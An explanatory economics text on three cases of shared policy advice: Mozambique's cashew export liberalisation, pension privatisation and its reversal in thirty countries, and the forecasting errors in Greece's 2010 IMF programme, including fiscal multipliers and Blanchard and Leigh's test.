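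The government began to loosen the ban in 1991/92, replacing it with a quota and a 60% export tax. By 1996/97 it had removed the quota and cut the tax to 14%. The tax fell by less than the difference between these rates, because the 60% applied only to the gap between the export price and the lower price that local factories paid, while the 14% applied to the whole export price. If factories paid 40% of the export price, as the World Bank estimated, the earlier tax amounted to about 36% of the export price.

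The textbook argument for removing such restrictions is that an export ban leaves farmers with only local factories to sell to, so the factories can pay less than foreign buyers would. Farmers then have little reason to look after their trees, and the factories use workers and machines that could produce more elsewhere. On this view, if exports were free, factories would have to match the foreign price, so farmers would earn more and bring more nuts to market. Some factories would close, but their workers would find other jobs, and the country as a whole would be better off.

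The argument also appealed to people who cared about poverty. About a million farming households, among the poorest in the country, grew cashews, while the factories employed about 10,000 workers. Johannes Zutt, a World Bank official, later called the reform one of the few pro-poor measures the Bank could carry out at the time.

The World Bank relied on a 1995 study by a consultant, Hilmar Hilmarsson, who thought Mozambique's cashew factories were not viable. Their machines broke more kernels than hand shelling did in India, and broken kernels could sell for half the price of whole ones. Hilmarsson calculated that in the early 1990s the factories had added almost no value to the raw nuts, and in some cases had reduced it. But the calculation depended heavily on cashew prices, and later figures showed the factories adding value from 1994/95 to 1996/97. In 1996 the Bank's private-sector arm,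 the International Finance Corporation, invested $3 million in one of the mechanised factories.

Hilmarsson's study also forecast that farmers' earnings from cashews would rise from $4 million in 1993 to nearly $70 million by 2008, according to Jeter's (2000) Washington Post article, *In Mozambique, a Less Than a Helpful Hand*.

### How Mozambique came to agree

In 1995 the World Bank planned to lend Mozambique $665 million over five years if the government met conditions that included freeing the cashew trade, and $240 million if it did not. The government accepted that the export tax on raw cashews should go, but wanted ten years to remove it. The Bank refused, and they settled on five.

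Mozambican officials and the Bank gave different accounts of the pressure. The officials told Jeter that the Bank had threatened to cancel more than $520 million in loans. Pascoal Mocumbi, the prime minister, said at the time that the country sometimes had to "accept things that are not in our interest". James Coates, the Bank's representative, replied that the Bank only offered advice. Phyllis Pomerantz, a former country director, said the cashew reform had not been a specific loan condition. Her claim is hard to accept in any practical sense, because the two lending plans differed by more than $400 million. Michael Weber, an American agricultural economist who supported the reform, said the Bank had "played hardball".

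The government did the reforms in the wrong order. The Bank had advised it to free exports first and then sell the factories, so that buyers would know what they were getting. By the end of 1994 the government had sold all the state factories, mostly to Mozambican investors, while limits on raw cashew exports still protected the industry. The owners said the government had promised to keep protecting them while they repaired the machinery. Within two years the tax on raw exports was down to 14%.

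In 1997 factory owners confronted the Bank's president, James Wolfensohn, when he visited Mozambique. He ordered a new study from the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche, which recommended protecting the factories for a time. The tax stayed at 14% instead of falling to zero, and in 1999 parliament raised it to between 18% and 22%. By 2001 all the large mechanised factories had closed.

### Who gained and who lost

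McMillan and her co-authors estimated the effects by comparing average prices and quantities from 1991/92 to 2000/01 with what they thought would have happened under the ban. They assumed that farmers would have sold 35,000 tonnes a year, the wartime average, for about $134 a tonne. Farmers actually sold 44,300 tonnes a year at about $268. Multiplying the $134 price rise by the average of the two quantities gives farmers a gain of $5.3 million a year. Divided among a million households, this is $5.30 each, or less than four days' pay at the minimum wage.

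The efficiency gain is the increase in the income of the whole economy, whoever receives it. It has three parts:

- About 22,800 tonnes a year went abroad instead of to local factories. Exporters received $584 a tonne after tax, while factories under the ban would have paid $269. Some of these nuts were worth nearly as much to the factories as to foreign buyers, so economists count half of the $315 difference, which gives $3.6 million.
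- The government collected $87 a tonne in export tax on the same nuts, or $2.0 million.
- Farmers brought more nuts to market, on which traders made an extra profit of about $1.1 million.

The total is $6.6 million a year, or 0.14% of Mozambique's national output. It is a net figure, because the factories lost much of what others gained:

| Group | Change in income per year |
|---|---|
| Farmers | +$5.3 million |
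| Traders and exporters | +$8.2 million |
| Government | +$2.0 million |
| Factory owners | −$8.9 million |
| **Efficiency gain** | **+$6.6 million** |
| Workers who lost factory jobs | −$6.1 million |

The last row is the cost of lost jobs, which is temporary in the textbook argument. When the government sold the factories, they employed 8,091 workers, who each earned about $750 a year. If none of them found other work, the economy lost $6.1 million a year in output, which almost cancels the gain.

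Some of the assumptions favour the reform. McMillan and colleagues attributed the whole increase in sales since the war to the reform, although peace alone would have brought some farmers back to their trees. They also assumed that farmers would have received 20% of the export price under the ban, but farmers were receiving about 25% when the ban ended. They therefore treat $6.6 million as an upper limit.

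The estimate of lost output is less certain and probably too high. It assumes that none of the workers found even informal work and that all the factories would have stayed open under the ban, despite old machines and a shortage of nuts. The loss would also shrink each year as workers found jobs, while farmers could keep getting a better price. Still, a family that lost a factory wage lost about 140 times what the average farming household gained.

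The Bank predicted that, at worst, sales would rise by 20,000 tonnes and farmers would earn $24.5 million a year from cashews. Sales actually rose by about 10,000 tonnes, and farmers earned $13 million. The reform therefore failed by its own stated aims, although farm prices did rise, as the Bank had expected.

### What the textbook argument left out

Traders kept much of the money. A farmer sold to a small trader, who sold to a wholesaler, who sold to an exporter or a factory. At each stage a few buyers could hold the price down, so only 40–50% of a rise in the export price reached the farmer.

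McMillan and her co-authors used a simple model to show why adding competition at one stage would not help much. Suppose that *n* buyers compete at a stage, and that sellers offer *ε*% more nuts when the price rises by 1%. The sellers then receive this share of the price at the next stage:

share = *nε* / (1 + *nε*)

The Bank's study put *ε* at 0.25. With 11 small traders, 16 wholesalers, and 18 exporters and factories, the three groups pass on 73%, 80% and 82% of the price they receive. Multiplying these shares gives the farmer 48% of the final price. A farmer who can reach only one trader gets at most 20%, however many exporters compete in the port. Most villages had one trading post or none. The model ignores transport, so its estimate of the effect of traders' market power includes some costs that were due to bad roads.

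The Bank could have foreseen this problem. Its own 1995 report described the wholesalers as few, well organised and financially strong, and noted that traders typically kept about half of the factory price. Pomerantz said the Bank had hoped for enough competition among traders.

India's position in the market also weakened the case for the reform. In the 1990s, India bought 84% of the raw cashews traded in the world and was in effect the only buyer of Mozambique's. Mozambique had sold kernels to 15 countries in 1990, before the reform, so switching to raw nuts left it in a weaker bargaining position. The reform may have made this worse, because the number of Mozambican exporters competing to sell to India rose from three to about ten.

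Indian subsidies, which critics of the Bank also often complained about, weaken the critics' case. If India's government helps its factories pay more for raw nuts, Mozambique gains by selling the nuts raw. India's power as the only large buyer is a much better reason for Mozambique to keep some factories of its own.

The most damaging omission was farmers' expectations. A cashew tree takes three to five years to bear fruit, so planting one makes sense only if the farmer expects good prices years later. Most farmers did not know that the policy had changed, because the government never announced the timetable for removing the tax. Those who did know had reason to doubt that the change would last, because the government had adopted it to get loans and could easily reverse a tax cut. The 1999 tax increase and a brief embargo on raw cashew exports to India in 2001 justified these doubts. Farmers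 planted about a million trees a year, only enough to replace those that died. Some factory owners and workers also seem to have waited for protection to return instead of moving to other businesses or jobs.

McMillan and her co-authors thought the government could have made better prices more believable by spending money it could not recover, for example on roads, credit for traders or research on faster-growing trees. Better roads would also have brought more buyers to the villages.

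### The World Bank, its critics and Krugman

The World Bank continued to defend the reform. In *Mozambique's Cashew Crop*, a letter to The Washington Post, the Bank's country director wrote that the tax had held down the incomes of about a million poor farmers to protect 10,000 jobs (Mans, 2000). He said that inflation-adjusted prices for raw nuts had risen from 10 to 18 cents a pound since 1994. The Bank's supporters pointed out that many factory owners were also traders who exported raw nuts whenever that paid better, while complaining that their factories had none.

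The American economist Paul Krugman argued in The New York Times in April 2000 that the export tax made poor farmers subsidise a small group of factory owners and workers with political influence, and that the Bank was right to make loans depend on cutting it. Naiman (2000), a campaigner at a Washington think tank, replied that the Deloitte report had found no gain for farmers and that Mozambique earned an extra $130 a ton by processing its own nuts. McMillan and her co-authors could not find that finding about farmers in the report, which said that large farmers who could afford to store their nuts had benefited. But Krugman's view of the workers as privileged was also doubtful, since most workers at the former state factories were women with little political power.

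McMillan and her co-authors criticised both the activists and the economists. The poorest farmers were getting a better price, but few of the activists had checked. The economists had relied on general theory without finding out what had happened in Mozambique. The two sides could argue for so long partly because one cited percentages and the other pointed to closed factories. Farm prices doubled, but cashews provided less than 5% of an average grower's household income, so the increase made little difference to most families.

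Rodrik (2002), in *Cashews and Nutty Policies in Mozambique*, also rejected the usual defence that African governments had carried out good reforms badly. He blamed the design of the reforms, which took too little account of local conditions and politics. This is persuasive for cashews, because the plan depended on the government convincing farmers of a policy it had itself resisted. However, the government also made its own mistakes, such as selling the factories first, which nobody at the Bank had told it to do.

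The Bank's position softened later. In *Mozambique Cashew reforms revisited*, a World Bank paper, Aksoy and Yagci found that farmers' cash income from cashews roughly tripled between 1993–94 and 1999–2000. Export prices then fell by more than 40%, and farmers lost more than half of that income. By 2007–08 the price they received, after inflation, was only 8% higher than before the main reforms, partly because Mozambique's currency had strengthened. The reform included no plan for a fall in world prices. Aksoy and Yagci still thought the Bank had been right about the old factories, since all of them closed despite a subsidy of almost 25%, and similar factories closed in Tanzania. But they concluded that both sides had neglected the investment and practical support that growers needed most. Surveys found that many farmers left diseased trees untreated because they didn't know how to treat them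 or couldn't get the chemicals, problems that a higher price could not solve.

Mozambican officials had raised some of these problems with the Bank in the 1990s, saying that its study used figures from an unusually bad harvest just after the war and ignored India's advantages. José Nhalungo, a director at the foreign ministry, told Jeter that the Bank had refused to listen. "We did not go to Harvard, I suppose," he said. He agreed, however, that liberalisation was generally a good idea.

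The argument resumed in Maputo in August 2026, when José Sulemane, who had spent 20 years at the IMF, said that Mozambique had accepted the reform without properly studying its effects. A newsletter critical of the Bank, published in allAfrica's *Mozambique* (2026), disputed this, saying that ministers had raised the workers' position with the Bank but feared losing all their aid. The economist Roberto Tibana alleged that the Bank wanted cheap Mozambican nuts to rescue a cashew project it had financed in India. The newsletter gave no supporting documents, and the wish to help farmers is enough to explain the Bank's advice.

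### The industry since the factories closed

Cashew processing recovered for a time, in a form closer to what the Bank had recommended. Donors helped investors open small factories near the farms, and workers in these factories shelled nuts by hand, as in India. By 2009 there were 25 of them. Mozambique processed 40,000 tons of nuts in 2020, according to the African Cashew Alliance's *Tanzania's Cashew Processing Hits Five-Year High*, compared with 8,000 tonnes in 1999/2000.

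The new plants also had protection that the Bank had opposed. Club of Mozambique reported that President Filipe Nyusi credited the export tax of 18–22% with reviving the industry. The tax probably helped by keeping some raw nuts in the country, but the plants also had donor money and cheaper methods, so the effects are hard to separate.

Since 2020 processing has shrunk again, and several plants have closed for lack of capital and raw nuts. Nuts are short despite good harvests. Farmers and traders marketed about 195,400 tonnes in the 2024/25 season, according to Club of Mozambique's *Angola to import pre-germinated oil palm seeds, improved cashew seeds from Mozambique*, more than four times the average of the 1990s. Most of the money now comes from raw exports, which earned $68.4 million in the first quarter of 2026, compared with $2.9 million for kernels, according to Zitamar News' *The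 cashew rules are the easy part*. Vietnam has joined India as a large buyer because it has also built up a big processing industry. Jornal Económico's *Caju lidera entre exportações agrícolas de Moçambique com 70,9 milhões de euros* (2026) names the two as the main destinations for Mozambique's nuts.

The official tax on raw exports is still 18%, and the government has proposed raising it to 22%. Industry sources told Zitamar News that exporters routinely avoid the tax by bribing officials or under-declaring their cargo, which lets them outbid factories that pay their taxes. If the sources are right, neither raising the tax nor abolishing it, as the Bank originally advised, would help the factories much until customs officers collect what exporters already owe.

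## Private pension accounts copied across thirty countries

The cashew reform affected one crop in one country, but outside advisers recommended much the same pension reform to governments from Peru to Kazakhstan. They advised replacing some or all of the state pension with private savings accounts. In *Reversing Pension Privatization*, Ortiz, Durán-Valverde and colleagues (2018) counted 30 countries that did this between 1981 and 2014, and 18 that had fully or partly reversed it by 2018. They wrote for the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency that had opposed the plan throughout.

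### Chile's accounts and the World Bank's three pillars

Most state pensions are pay-as-you-go, which means the government pays this year's pensions with this year's contributions from workers. Workers earn a right to a pension, usually based on their wages and years of work, and the next generation pays for it.

In 1981 Chile's military government switched to individual accounts but kept state pensions for the armed forces. It acted on the advice of free-market economists who had trained at the University of Chicago. Employees had to pay into an account that a private company invested for them, and on retirement they used the balance to buy a regular income from an insurer. Employers stopped contributing but had to raise wages by 11%. A worker's pension now depended on their savings, the investment returns and the company's fees.

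The World Bank promoted a modified version in its 1994 report *Averting the Old Age Crisis*, which recommended three "pillars": a state pension to limit poverty, compulsory private accounts to replace earnings, and voluntary saving on top. Its main argument was that populations were ageing, leaving fewer workers to support each pensioner. If a pension equals half the average wage, each worker must contribute 12.5% of pay when there are four workers for each pensioner, and 25% when there are two. The report also argued that the accounts could increase saving, develop financial markets and make people more willing to contribute.

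Between 1994 and 1999 the Bank held more than 100 seminars and presentations on the report and related research. From 1984 to 2005 it helped 68 countries change their pension systems, sometimes through structural adjustment loans, but many of these changes did not involve private accounts. The IMF, USAID and regional development banks also encouraged governments to adopt them.

The ILO objected that the accounts would shift risk to workers and that governments would struggle to pay for the change. It preferred adjusting the retirement age, contribution rates and benefits of existing schemes. Joseph Stiglitz, then the World Bank's chief economist, also criticised the case for private accounts in 1999.

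### Why the switch is expensive

When workers' contributions go into private accounts, the state loses that income but still owes pensions to people who have already retired. It also owes older workers for their years in the old scheme. The resulting shortfall can last for decades.

An invented country collects 100 billion pesos a year in pension contributions and pays all of it out in pensions. The government then redirects 60 billion a year of the contributions into private accounts and keeps 40 billion for a smaller state pension. Wages and population stay the same, and the pension bill falls by the same amount each year as people with rights under the old scheme die.

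| Billion pesos a year | Before | Year 1 | Year 21 | Year 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions to the state | 100 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Contributions to private accounts | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Pensions the state must pay | 100 | 100 | 70 | 40 |
| **State's shortfall** | **0** | **60** | **30** | **0** |

The shortfalls add up to 1,230 billion pesos, or more than twelve years of contributions, before interest. If the government raises taxes or cuts spending to cover them, people of working age pay twice, once for their parents' pensions and once for their own.

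If the government borrows instead, it sells 60 billion pesos of bonds in the first year. The pension funds have 60 billion to invest and may buy them all. The country then saves no more than before, because the government's borrowing cancels out the workers' saving. The workers still depend on the government to pay them in old age, and they also pay a company to hold the bonds.

The borrowing partly replaces an existing obligation, because the state had already promised the old pensions and will owe smaller ones in future. But lenders and deficit rules count bonds and usually leave out pension promises, so the government looks more indebted and may have trouble borrowing.

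Forecasts of this cost were far too low. According to Ortiz and colleagues, the World Bank first expected Bolivia's transition to cost 0.2% of national output in 2040 and later raised the figure to 1.7%. In Argentina, early estimates ranged from a cost of 0.2% to a surplus of 0.2%, but the Bank later estimated a cost of 3.6%. Some of the error came from leaving out the lost contributions, but the World Bank's evaluators noted that both countries also paid out more than expected because of fraudulent claims and lax interpretation of the rules.

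### What counts as a reversal

Of the 30 adopters, 14 were in Latin America, 14 in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, and two in Africa (Nigeria and Ghana). Nine of the 18 reversals ended the compulsory private accounts or closed them to new members. The other nine only reduced the accounts or changed who ran them. Latvia, for example, cut the contribution to private accounts from 8% of pay to 2%.

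The count of reversals includes some borderline cases. Bulgaria is counted because it cancelled a planned increase in contributions to the accounts, and Kazakhstan because it moved the accounts to a state-run fund. The count also includes Nicaragua, which had passed a law to create accounts but put the reform on hold.

Since 2018, some countries have scaled back private accounts and others have kept them. Estonia made its accounts voluntary in 2021 and let people withdraw their savings. Uruguay's voters rejected a proposal to abolish private accounts in 2024, and Chile kept its accounts in a 2025 reform that brought back employer contributions.

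### Fees, coverage and pensions

Advocates expected competition between pension companies to keep fees low, and expected more people to contribute once the money went into their own accounts. Figures that Ortiz and colleagues collected show neither:

| Country | Running costs as a share of contributions | Share of the labour force contributing |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 6.6% (1990) to 50.8% (2002) | 46% (1993) to 35% (2002), men only |
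| Chile | 8.0% (1980) to 19.5% (2002) | 64% (1980) to 61% (2007) |
| Colombia | 2.6% (1993) to 25.9% (2002) | About 28% in both 1991 and 2010 |
| Hungary | 2.0% (1998) to 14.5% (2007) | About 75% (before 1998) to 71.8% (2009) |

Argentina's fees fell from about 3.5% of pay in 1995 to about 2.5% in 2002. They still took half of contributions that year, largely because the minimum contribution was then only 5% of pay. Any invested scheme costs more to run than one that pays contributions straight out as pensions, but the companies added avoidable costs, such as marketing. The economists Nicholas Barr and Peter Diamond calculated that an annual charge of one percentage point over a working life reduces the eventual pension by about a fifth.

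Private accounts were supposed to raise coverage, and they failed to do so. One likely reason is that a street trader with no formal employer had nobody to deduct contributions, whichever scheme was in place. The coverage figures don't show that the accounts drove people away. Argentina was in a deep recession by 2002, and the declines in Chile and Hungary were small.

Pensions often fell short too. Before the reform, Polish pensions averaged 67% of a worker's former pay. Workers had heard that they would receive at least 71%, but the figure fell below 40%. The private accounts were probably not the main cause, because Poland had also changed its state pension so that benefits depended on each worker's contributions, and pensions stayed low after the government took back most of the private savings.

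### The World Bank's review of its own advice

In 2006 the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group reviewed two decades of the Bank's pension lending. It rated three-quarters of the loans' pension components satisfactory. It also found that coverage had not risen in most of the countries that adopted private accounts, and it found little evidence of higher national saving or stronger financial markets.

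The Bank's strategy recommended private accounts only for countries with stable public finances, sound banks and capable regulators. The evaluators found that the Bank often followed this rule and, where conditions were poor, supported changes only to the state pension. But it also backed private accounts in countries that did not qualify. Inflation was above 35% in Ecuador, Peru and Uruguay when they began their reforms. Russia, Ukraine, Romania and Kazakhstan had weak banking systems. Thirteen countries that received the Bank's support ranked in the bottom half of the world for control of corruption, although their citizens would have to trust private companies with their savings for 40 years.

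Many funds held mostly government bonds, which made up 83% of investments in Mexico and 77% in Argentina at the end of 2002. The evaluators thought such funds had much the same economic effect as pay-as-you-go pensions, because both rely on the government to pay later. They also criticised the Bank for concentrating on deficits and neglecting poverty in old age. Eight Latin American countries with low coverage adopted accounts with its support, but only Bolivia also created a comprehensive pension for people outside the formal system. The World Bank's *Pension Reform*, a two-page summary of the review, advised staff to "not oversell" the benefits for saving and financial markets.

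### Argentina, from adoption to reversal

Argentina introduced private accounts in 1994, and the IMF included pension reform in its loan conditions. Workers kept a basic state pension and could choose either a private account or a second state pension on top of it.

By 2000 Argentina's state pension scheme had a deficit of 3.3% of national output. A little under half of that, about 1.5% of output, came from contributions going to private accounts instead. The government was borrowing heavily, and it defaulted at the end of 2001. During the crisis it forced pension funds to take on more of its debt. It also converted their dollar investments into pesos, and these lost two-thirds of their value when the peso fell. The funds' total value dropped from about $20.4 billion in 2000 to $11.7 billion in 2002. The government could still decide what the funds held, even though private accounts were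 meant to protect pensions from politicians.

In 2007 a new law let members return to the state scheme and enrolled new workers there unless they chose otherwise. In October 2008, with markets crashing and foreign credit scarce, President Cristina Kirchner's government announced that it would abolish the accounts. By December it had abolished them and moved around 9.5 million people and $25.5 billion into the state scheme. It used some of the money to repay foreign debt, pay family allowances and build public works.

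Ortiz and colleagues credit the return to a state system with improving coverage, especially for women, whose coverage rose from 68% in 2006 to 92% in 2010. Much of that increase came from a separate programme that gave pensions to people without the required 30 years of contributions. A government could run such a programme without abolishing private accounts.

### The case for the accounts

Defenders of private accounts say the governments of Argentina and Hungary took their citizens' savings to pay their own bills. In October 2010, while trying to meet the European Union's deficit limit of 3% of national output, Hungary's government stopped contributions from going to private funds. In December it passed a law moving members and their savings into the state scheme. Those who wanted to stay in a private fund risked losing future state pension rights, and about 2.93 million of the 3 million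 members moved, bringing $11 billion with them. The government used part of the money to repay an IMF loan and cover other urgent expenses. Even the ILO, which favoured returning to state pensions, advised against using the savings this way.

In the invented country above, abolishing the accounts would close the shortfall at once and give the government everything workers had saved, while most of the pensions it owed in return would come due years later. A government short of money would be tempted to do this even if the accounts were working well, so the number of reversals is weak evidence that accounts were bad for pensioners. But the accounts had helped to create the shortage. In Poland, the transition cost about 1.7% of national output a year, more than half the deficit that EU rules allowed.

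The defenders' strongest evidence is investment returns. In a pay-as-you-go scheme, contributions rise with wages, so wage growth is a rough guide to the return the scheme can offer. The World Bank's evaluators compared the accounts' returns with wage growth in ten countries and found that returns were higher in nine. In Chile, the accounts earned 10.5% a year after inflation, while wages grew by 1.8%. These returns were before fees, and in many countries they reflected the high interest that risky governments had to pay. Argentina's funds earned 11.7%, one of the highest returns in the comparison, despite the default.

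Niemietz (2026), in *The World Bank’s ‘Averting the Old-Age Crisis’ revisited, 32 years on*, argued that the Bank's advice was sound but that few governments had followed it. He found that, among rich countries, only Switzerland, Australia and the Netherlands were clearly close to the model. Private funds in Chile, the Netherlands, Iceland and several other countries had earned more than 2.5% a year after inflation for at least 20 years, a period that included the 2008 crash. These returns are good evidence that private pension funds can do well over a working life, but weaker evidence for the advice poorer countries received, because the Dutch, Swiss and Australian funds grew mainly on top of a state pension, so those governments did not have to replace contributions diverted from it.

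After Chile replaced its state pension scheme, national saving rose by several percentage points of output, according to studies that Niemietz cites. He attributes this to the government being willing to save rather than borrow to pay for the transition. The transition still cost 4.7% of national output in 2010, almost thirty years after the switch. Niemietz also accepted that pay-as-you-go pensions had adapted better than the World Bank predicted. The Bank's 1994 report expected pension spending in rich countries to exceed 15% of output by now, but Germany spends less than 12% and Japan less than 10%, partly because many countries raised the retirement age.

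### The same omissions in many countries

A correlated error is the same mistake made in many places at once because they all used the same source of advice. If 30 finance ministries had designed their pension reforms independently, some would probably have overestimated the transition cost and others underestimated it, and they could have learned from the ministries that got it right. Because they shared a plan, their errors tended to go the same way. Ortiz and colleagues concluded that planners had seriously underestimated the cost in all the reforming countries.

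The World Bank's evaluators found other omissions that recurred across countries. In many reforms, governments promised a minimum pension to people who had saved too little, but the Bank did not forecast what these promises would cost. In its country reports, the Bank often assumed that financial markets would develop once pension funds had money to invest, without checking whether the markets were ready.

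Borrowing governments were also badly placed to find such mistakes. The Bank supplied its forecasting model, PROST, but some countries had too few trained people to use it, and others found it too inflexible for their circumstances. The evaluators concluded that the Bank's help had not built enough local expertise to check pension finances regularly or update the reforms. Governments that all rely on one AI model could have the same difficulty finding its mistakes.

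The advice varied between countries. Eastern European governments generally kept larger state pensions than Latin American ones, and Chilean consultants and other donors also influenced the designs. The wave of reversals after 2008 does not prove a shared mistake, because the financial crisis hit all these countries at about the same time. The evaluators' findings are better evidence because they predate the crisis. But they came too late for most governments, because 26 of the 30 countries had adopted private accounts by the end of 2006, the year the review appeared.

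## Greece's 2010 rescue programme

Greece's rescue programme fell far short of its forecasts within two years, whereas the cost of private pension accounts took decades to emerge. The IMF lent part of the money, and its staff and evaluators have since described in detail how the forecasters arrived at their figures and what they doubted at the time.

### How Greece ran out of money

After Greece adopted the euro in 2001, its government could borrow almost as cheaply as Germany's. *Greece* (2013), an evaluation that IMF staff wrote after the programme ended, reports that interest payments fell from 11.5% of national output in the mid-1990s to 5% in the mid-2000s, and that the government spent all of that saving and more on wages and pensions. Greek wages and prices also rose faster than those elsewhere in the euro area, which made the country 20–30% less competitive.

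In October 2009 Greece's newly elected government announced that the budget was much worse than anyone had admitted. It raised the forecast deficit for that year from 4% of output to 12.5%, and the final figure was 15.5%. Investors demanded higher interest, and Greece had large bond repayments due in May 2010.

Greek and euro-area leaders at first rejected help from the IMF. The euro area changed its position in spring 2010, which left IMF staff about a month to agree on a programme with Greece, the European Commission and the European Central Bank. The IMF and the two European institutions became known as the troika.

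### The loans and their conditions

The programme offered Greece €110 billion over three years, with €30 billion from the IMF and €80 billion from other euro-area governments. The IMF's share was more than five times what a member of Greece's size could usually borrow.

In return, Greece had to improve its primary balance, which is the budget balance before interest payments, by 14.5% of output by 2014. Few countries had ever attempted an improvement that large. The government removed public employees' and pensioners' holiday bonuses, which had been worth two extra months' pay a year, raised the main rate of value-added tax from 21% to 23%, and later raised the retirement age from 60 to 65. It also promised to sell state property and open protected professions to competition.

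Countries that make large budget cuts often devalue their currency at the same time. This makes their exports cheaper, so foreign customers replace some of the spending that the cuts remove. Greece had no currency of its own to devalue, so the programme relied on "internal devaluation", which means making exports cheaper through lower wages and prices at home. This is slower, and it makes debts harder to repay because incomes fall while the debts stay the same.

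Greece could also have restructured its debt by getting lenders to accept less money or later payment. Euro-area governments ruled this out, so part of the rescue money went to repay bondholders in full.

The troika expected the economy to start growing again in 2012 and private investors to resume lending to Greece that year. It expected public debt to peak at 149% of output in 2013 and fall to 120% by 2020.

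### Forecast and outcome

Some of the later figures come from Schadler (2016), in *Living with Rules*, a paper for the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office:

| | Forecast in May 2010 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Output in 2012 compared with 2009 | −5.5% | −17% |
| Unemployment in 2012 | 15% | 25% |
| Improvement in the primary balance, 2009–2011 | 7.7% of output | 8.1% of output |
| Public debt in 2014 | Below 149% of output | 177% of output |
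| Return to borrowing from private investors | 2012 | Briefly, in 2014 |

Greece improved its budget by slightly more than planned, so the programme's defenders can't say that the government took the money without making the budget changes, as defenders of structural adjustment in Africa could say of governments there. They have a better case on the other reforms, many of which stalled. Greece did stay in the euro, as most Greeks wanted, and the crisis did not bring down other euro-area governments' finances as the lenders had feared.

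Growth under IMF programmes often falls short of the forecast, but rarely by as much as in Greece, where the shortfall was more than 11 percentage points over three years. *The IMF's Role in Greece* (Wyplosz and Sgherri, 2016) cites an earlier review of 159 programmes, in which growth fell short about 60% of the time. The average shortfall over two years was 1.5% of output, or 6.4% in countries where foreign investors had suddenly pulled out.

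### What a fiscal multiplier is

The fiscal multiplier is the change in national output caused by a one-unit change in government spending or taxes. If the government cuts pensions by €1 billion and output falls by €500 million, the multiplier is 0.5. It can be larger than 1, because pensioners who lose income spend less in shops, and the shopkeepers then have less to spend. It can also be small, for example if the central bank lowers interest rates in response to the cuts.

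IMF staff assumed a multiplier of 0.5 for Greece. In later versions of the programme they assumed about twice that. The difference matters for debt as well as for growth, as a simplified example shows. Suppose that without any cuts a country would have output of €100 billion and public debt of €130 billion, and that its government collects 40 cents in revenue from each euro of output, roughly as Greece's did. The government then cuts spending by €1 billion:

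| Multiplier | Output | Revenue lost | Debt | Debt as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | €99.5bn | €0.2bn | €129.2bn | 129.8% |
| 1 | €99.0bn | €0.4bn | €129.4bn | 130.7% |
| 1.5 | €98.5bn | €0.6bn | €129.6bn | 131.6% |

The cut immediately reduces the debt burden slightly if the multiplier is 0.5, but raises it in the first year if the multiplier is 1. Even then, the burden may fall later if output recovers and spending stays lower. A forecaster who assumes 0.5 when the true figure is 1 will therefore be too optimistic about debt as well as output.

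The design of the programme made the error worse. In most recessions people pay less tax and claim more benefits, which widens the deficit but cushions the fall in their spending. Greece's deficit targets were set as shares of output. When output fell more than expected, the lenders routinely tightened the limit in euros to keep the share on target, as Wyplosz and Sgherri describe. The government then had to find more savings during the slump, which deepened it. The lenders did not relax the targets until December 2011.

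### Why the multiplier was higher in Greece

Greece traded relatively little with other countries, so most of the lost spending had gone to Greek businesses. It had no currency of its own that could fall in value and attract foreign customers. The European Central Bank set interest rates for the whole euro area and had little room to cut them because they were already very low. Many households could not borrow to get through a bad year, so they cut their spending when their incomes fell.

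IMF staff warned in their May 2010 report that multipliers in an economy as closed as Greece's were "bound to be large". They still used a multiplier of 0.5, and later told Schadler that this was the central estimate of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, for its members. The report did not give the number, so readers could not see that it contradicted the warning.

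In October 2010 the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* estimated that multipliers were at least twice as high as usual when interest rates could not fall. The staff working on Greece did not publish a new estimate in response. This was a failure of external validity, the degree to which a result found in one place holds in another. An average for rich countries in ordinary years was a poor guide to Greece in 2010, and IMF economists had the information to see why.

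Assuming too low a multiplier could explain much of the early forecast error, but probably not all of it. Under the programme, Greece was to improve its primary balance by about 10% of output between 2009 and 2011, after adjusting for the recession. By a rough calculation, raising the multiplier from 0.5 to 1 adds about five percentage points to the expected fall in output. The forecast for 2011 was about seven points too high.

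### Reforms that existed mainly on paper

The lenders also expected reforms to attract private investment quickly enough to offset some of the cuts. But under the programme's own forecasts, Greece would become only about 3% more competitive by 2013, short of the 20–30% it needed. The IMF's evaluators questioned where growth would come from. Strikes, riots and talk of Greece leaving the euro then frightened investors and savers, and banks lost 30% of their deposits.

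The evaluators also concluded that the IMF had overestimated the government's commitment to the programme and its ability to carry out reforms. For example, the programme set a target of 400 completed audits of wealthy people by the end of 2011. Greece completed 404, but largely because of temporary incentives for taxpayers, and the tax authority was still badly short of staff. Revenue from value-added tax did not rise as a share of output after the rates went up, which may mean that more people were evading it.

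IMF staff responded to such problems with more detailed conditions. By the fifth review, one condition had nine parts. The IMF had advised Greece on its budget before and had sent economists there every year, yet the weakness of the Greek administration still seems to have surprised its staff. Private-sector workers lost jobs in huge numbers while high earners kept evading tax, and public support for the programme fell.

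### Blanchard and Leigh's test

To find out whether Greece was a special case or forecasters had made the same mistake elsewhere, Olivier Blanchard, then the IMF's chief economist, and his colleague Daniel Leigh compared forecasts across Europe. Forecasts that used the right multiplier would already have included the effect of planned cuts. If growth fell further below forecast in countries with larger cuts, that would suggest the assumed multiplier was too low.

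Blanchard and Leigh (2013), in *Growth Forecast Errors and Fiscal Multipliers*, estimated this equation:

growth forecast error = *α* + *β* × planned tightening + *ε*

The forecast error is actual combined growth in 2010 and 2011 minus the IMF's April 2010 forecast of it. Planned tightening is the budget improvement the IMF expected over the same two years, as a percentage of output and adjusted for the state of the economy. The constant *α* captures errors common to all countries, and *ε* is what remains unexplained. The coefficient of interest, *β*, should be zero if forecasters used the right multiplier.

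For 26 European economies, *β* was −1.095. For each additional 1% of output that a country planned to save, its output ended up about 1.1% lower than forecast and its unemployment rate about 0.6 percentage points higher. The multiplier in these forecasts was usually implicit, but Blanchard and Leigh thought it had averaged about 0.5. Adding the error gives a true multiplier of roughly 1.6, though they said only that it was well above 1.

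The result did not depend only on Greece. *β* was −0.776 without Germany and Greece, which had the largest planned budget changes, and −0.812 without the five countries that had IMF programmes. The first estimate was still statistically significant. *β* also changed little when Blanchard and Leigh allowed for countries' debts, trade deficits or troubled banks. But when they added ten advanced economies outside the original sample, the ordinary estimate fell to −0.538 and was no longer significant, largely because of a few unusual cases such as New Zealand, where an earthquake had upset the forecast. *β* was again close to −1 with methods that give such cases less weight.

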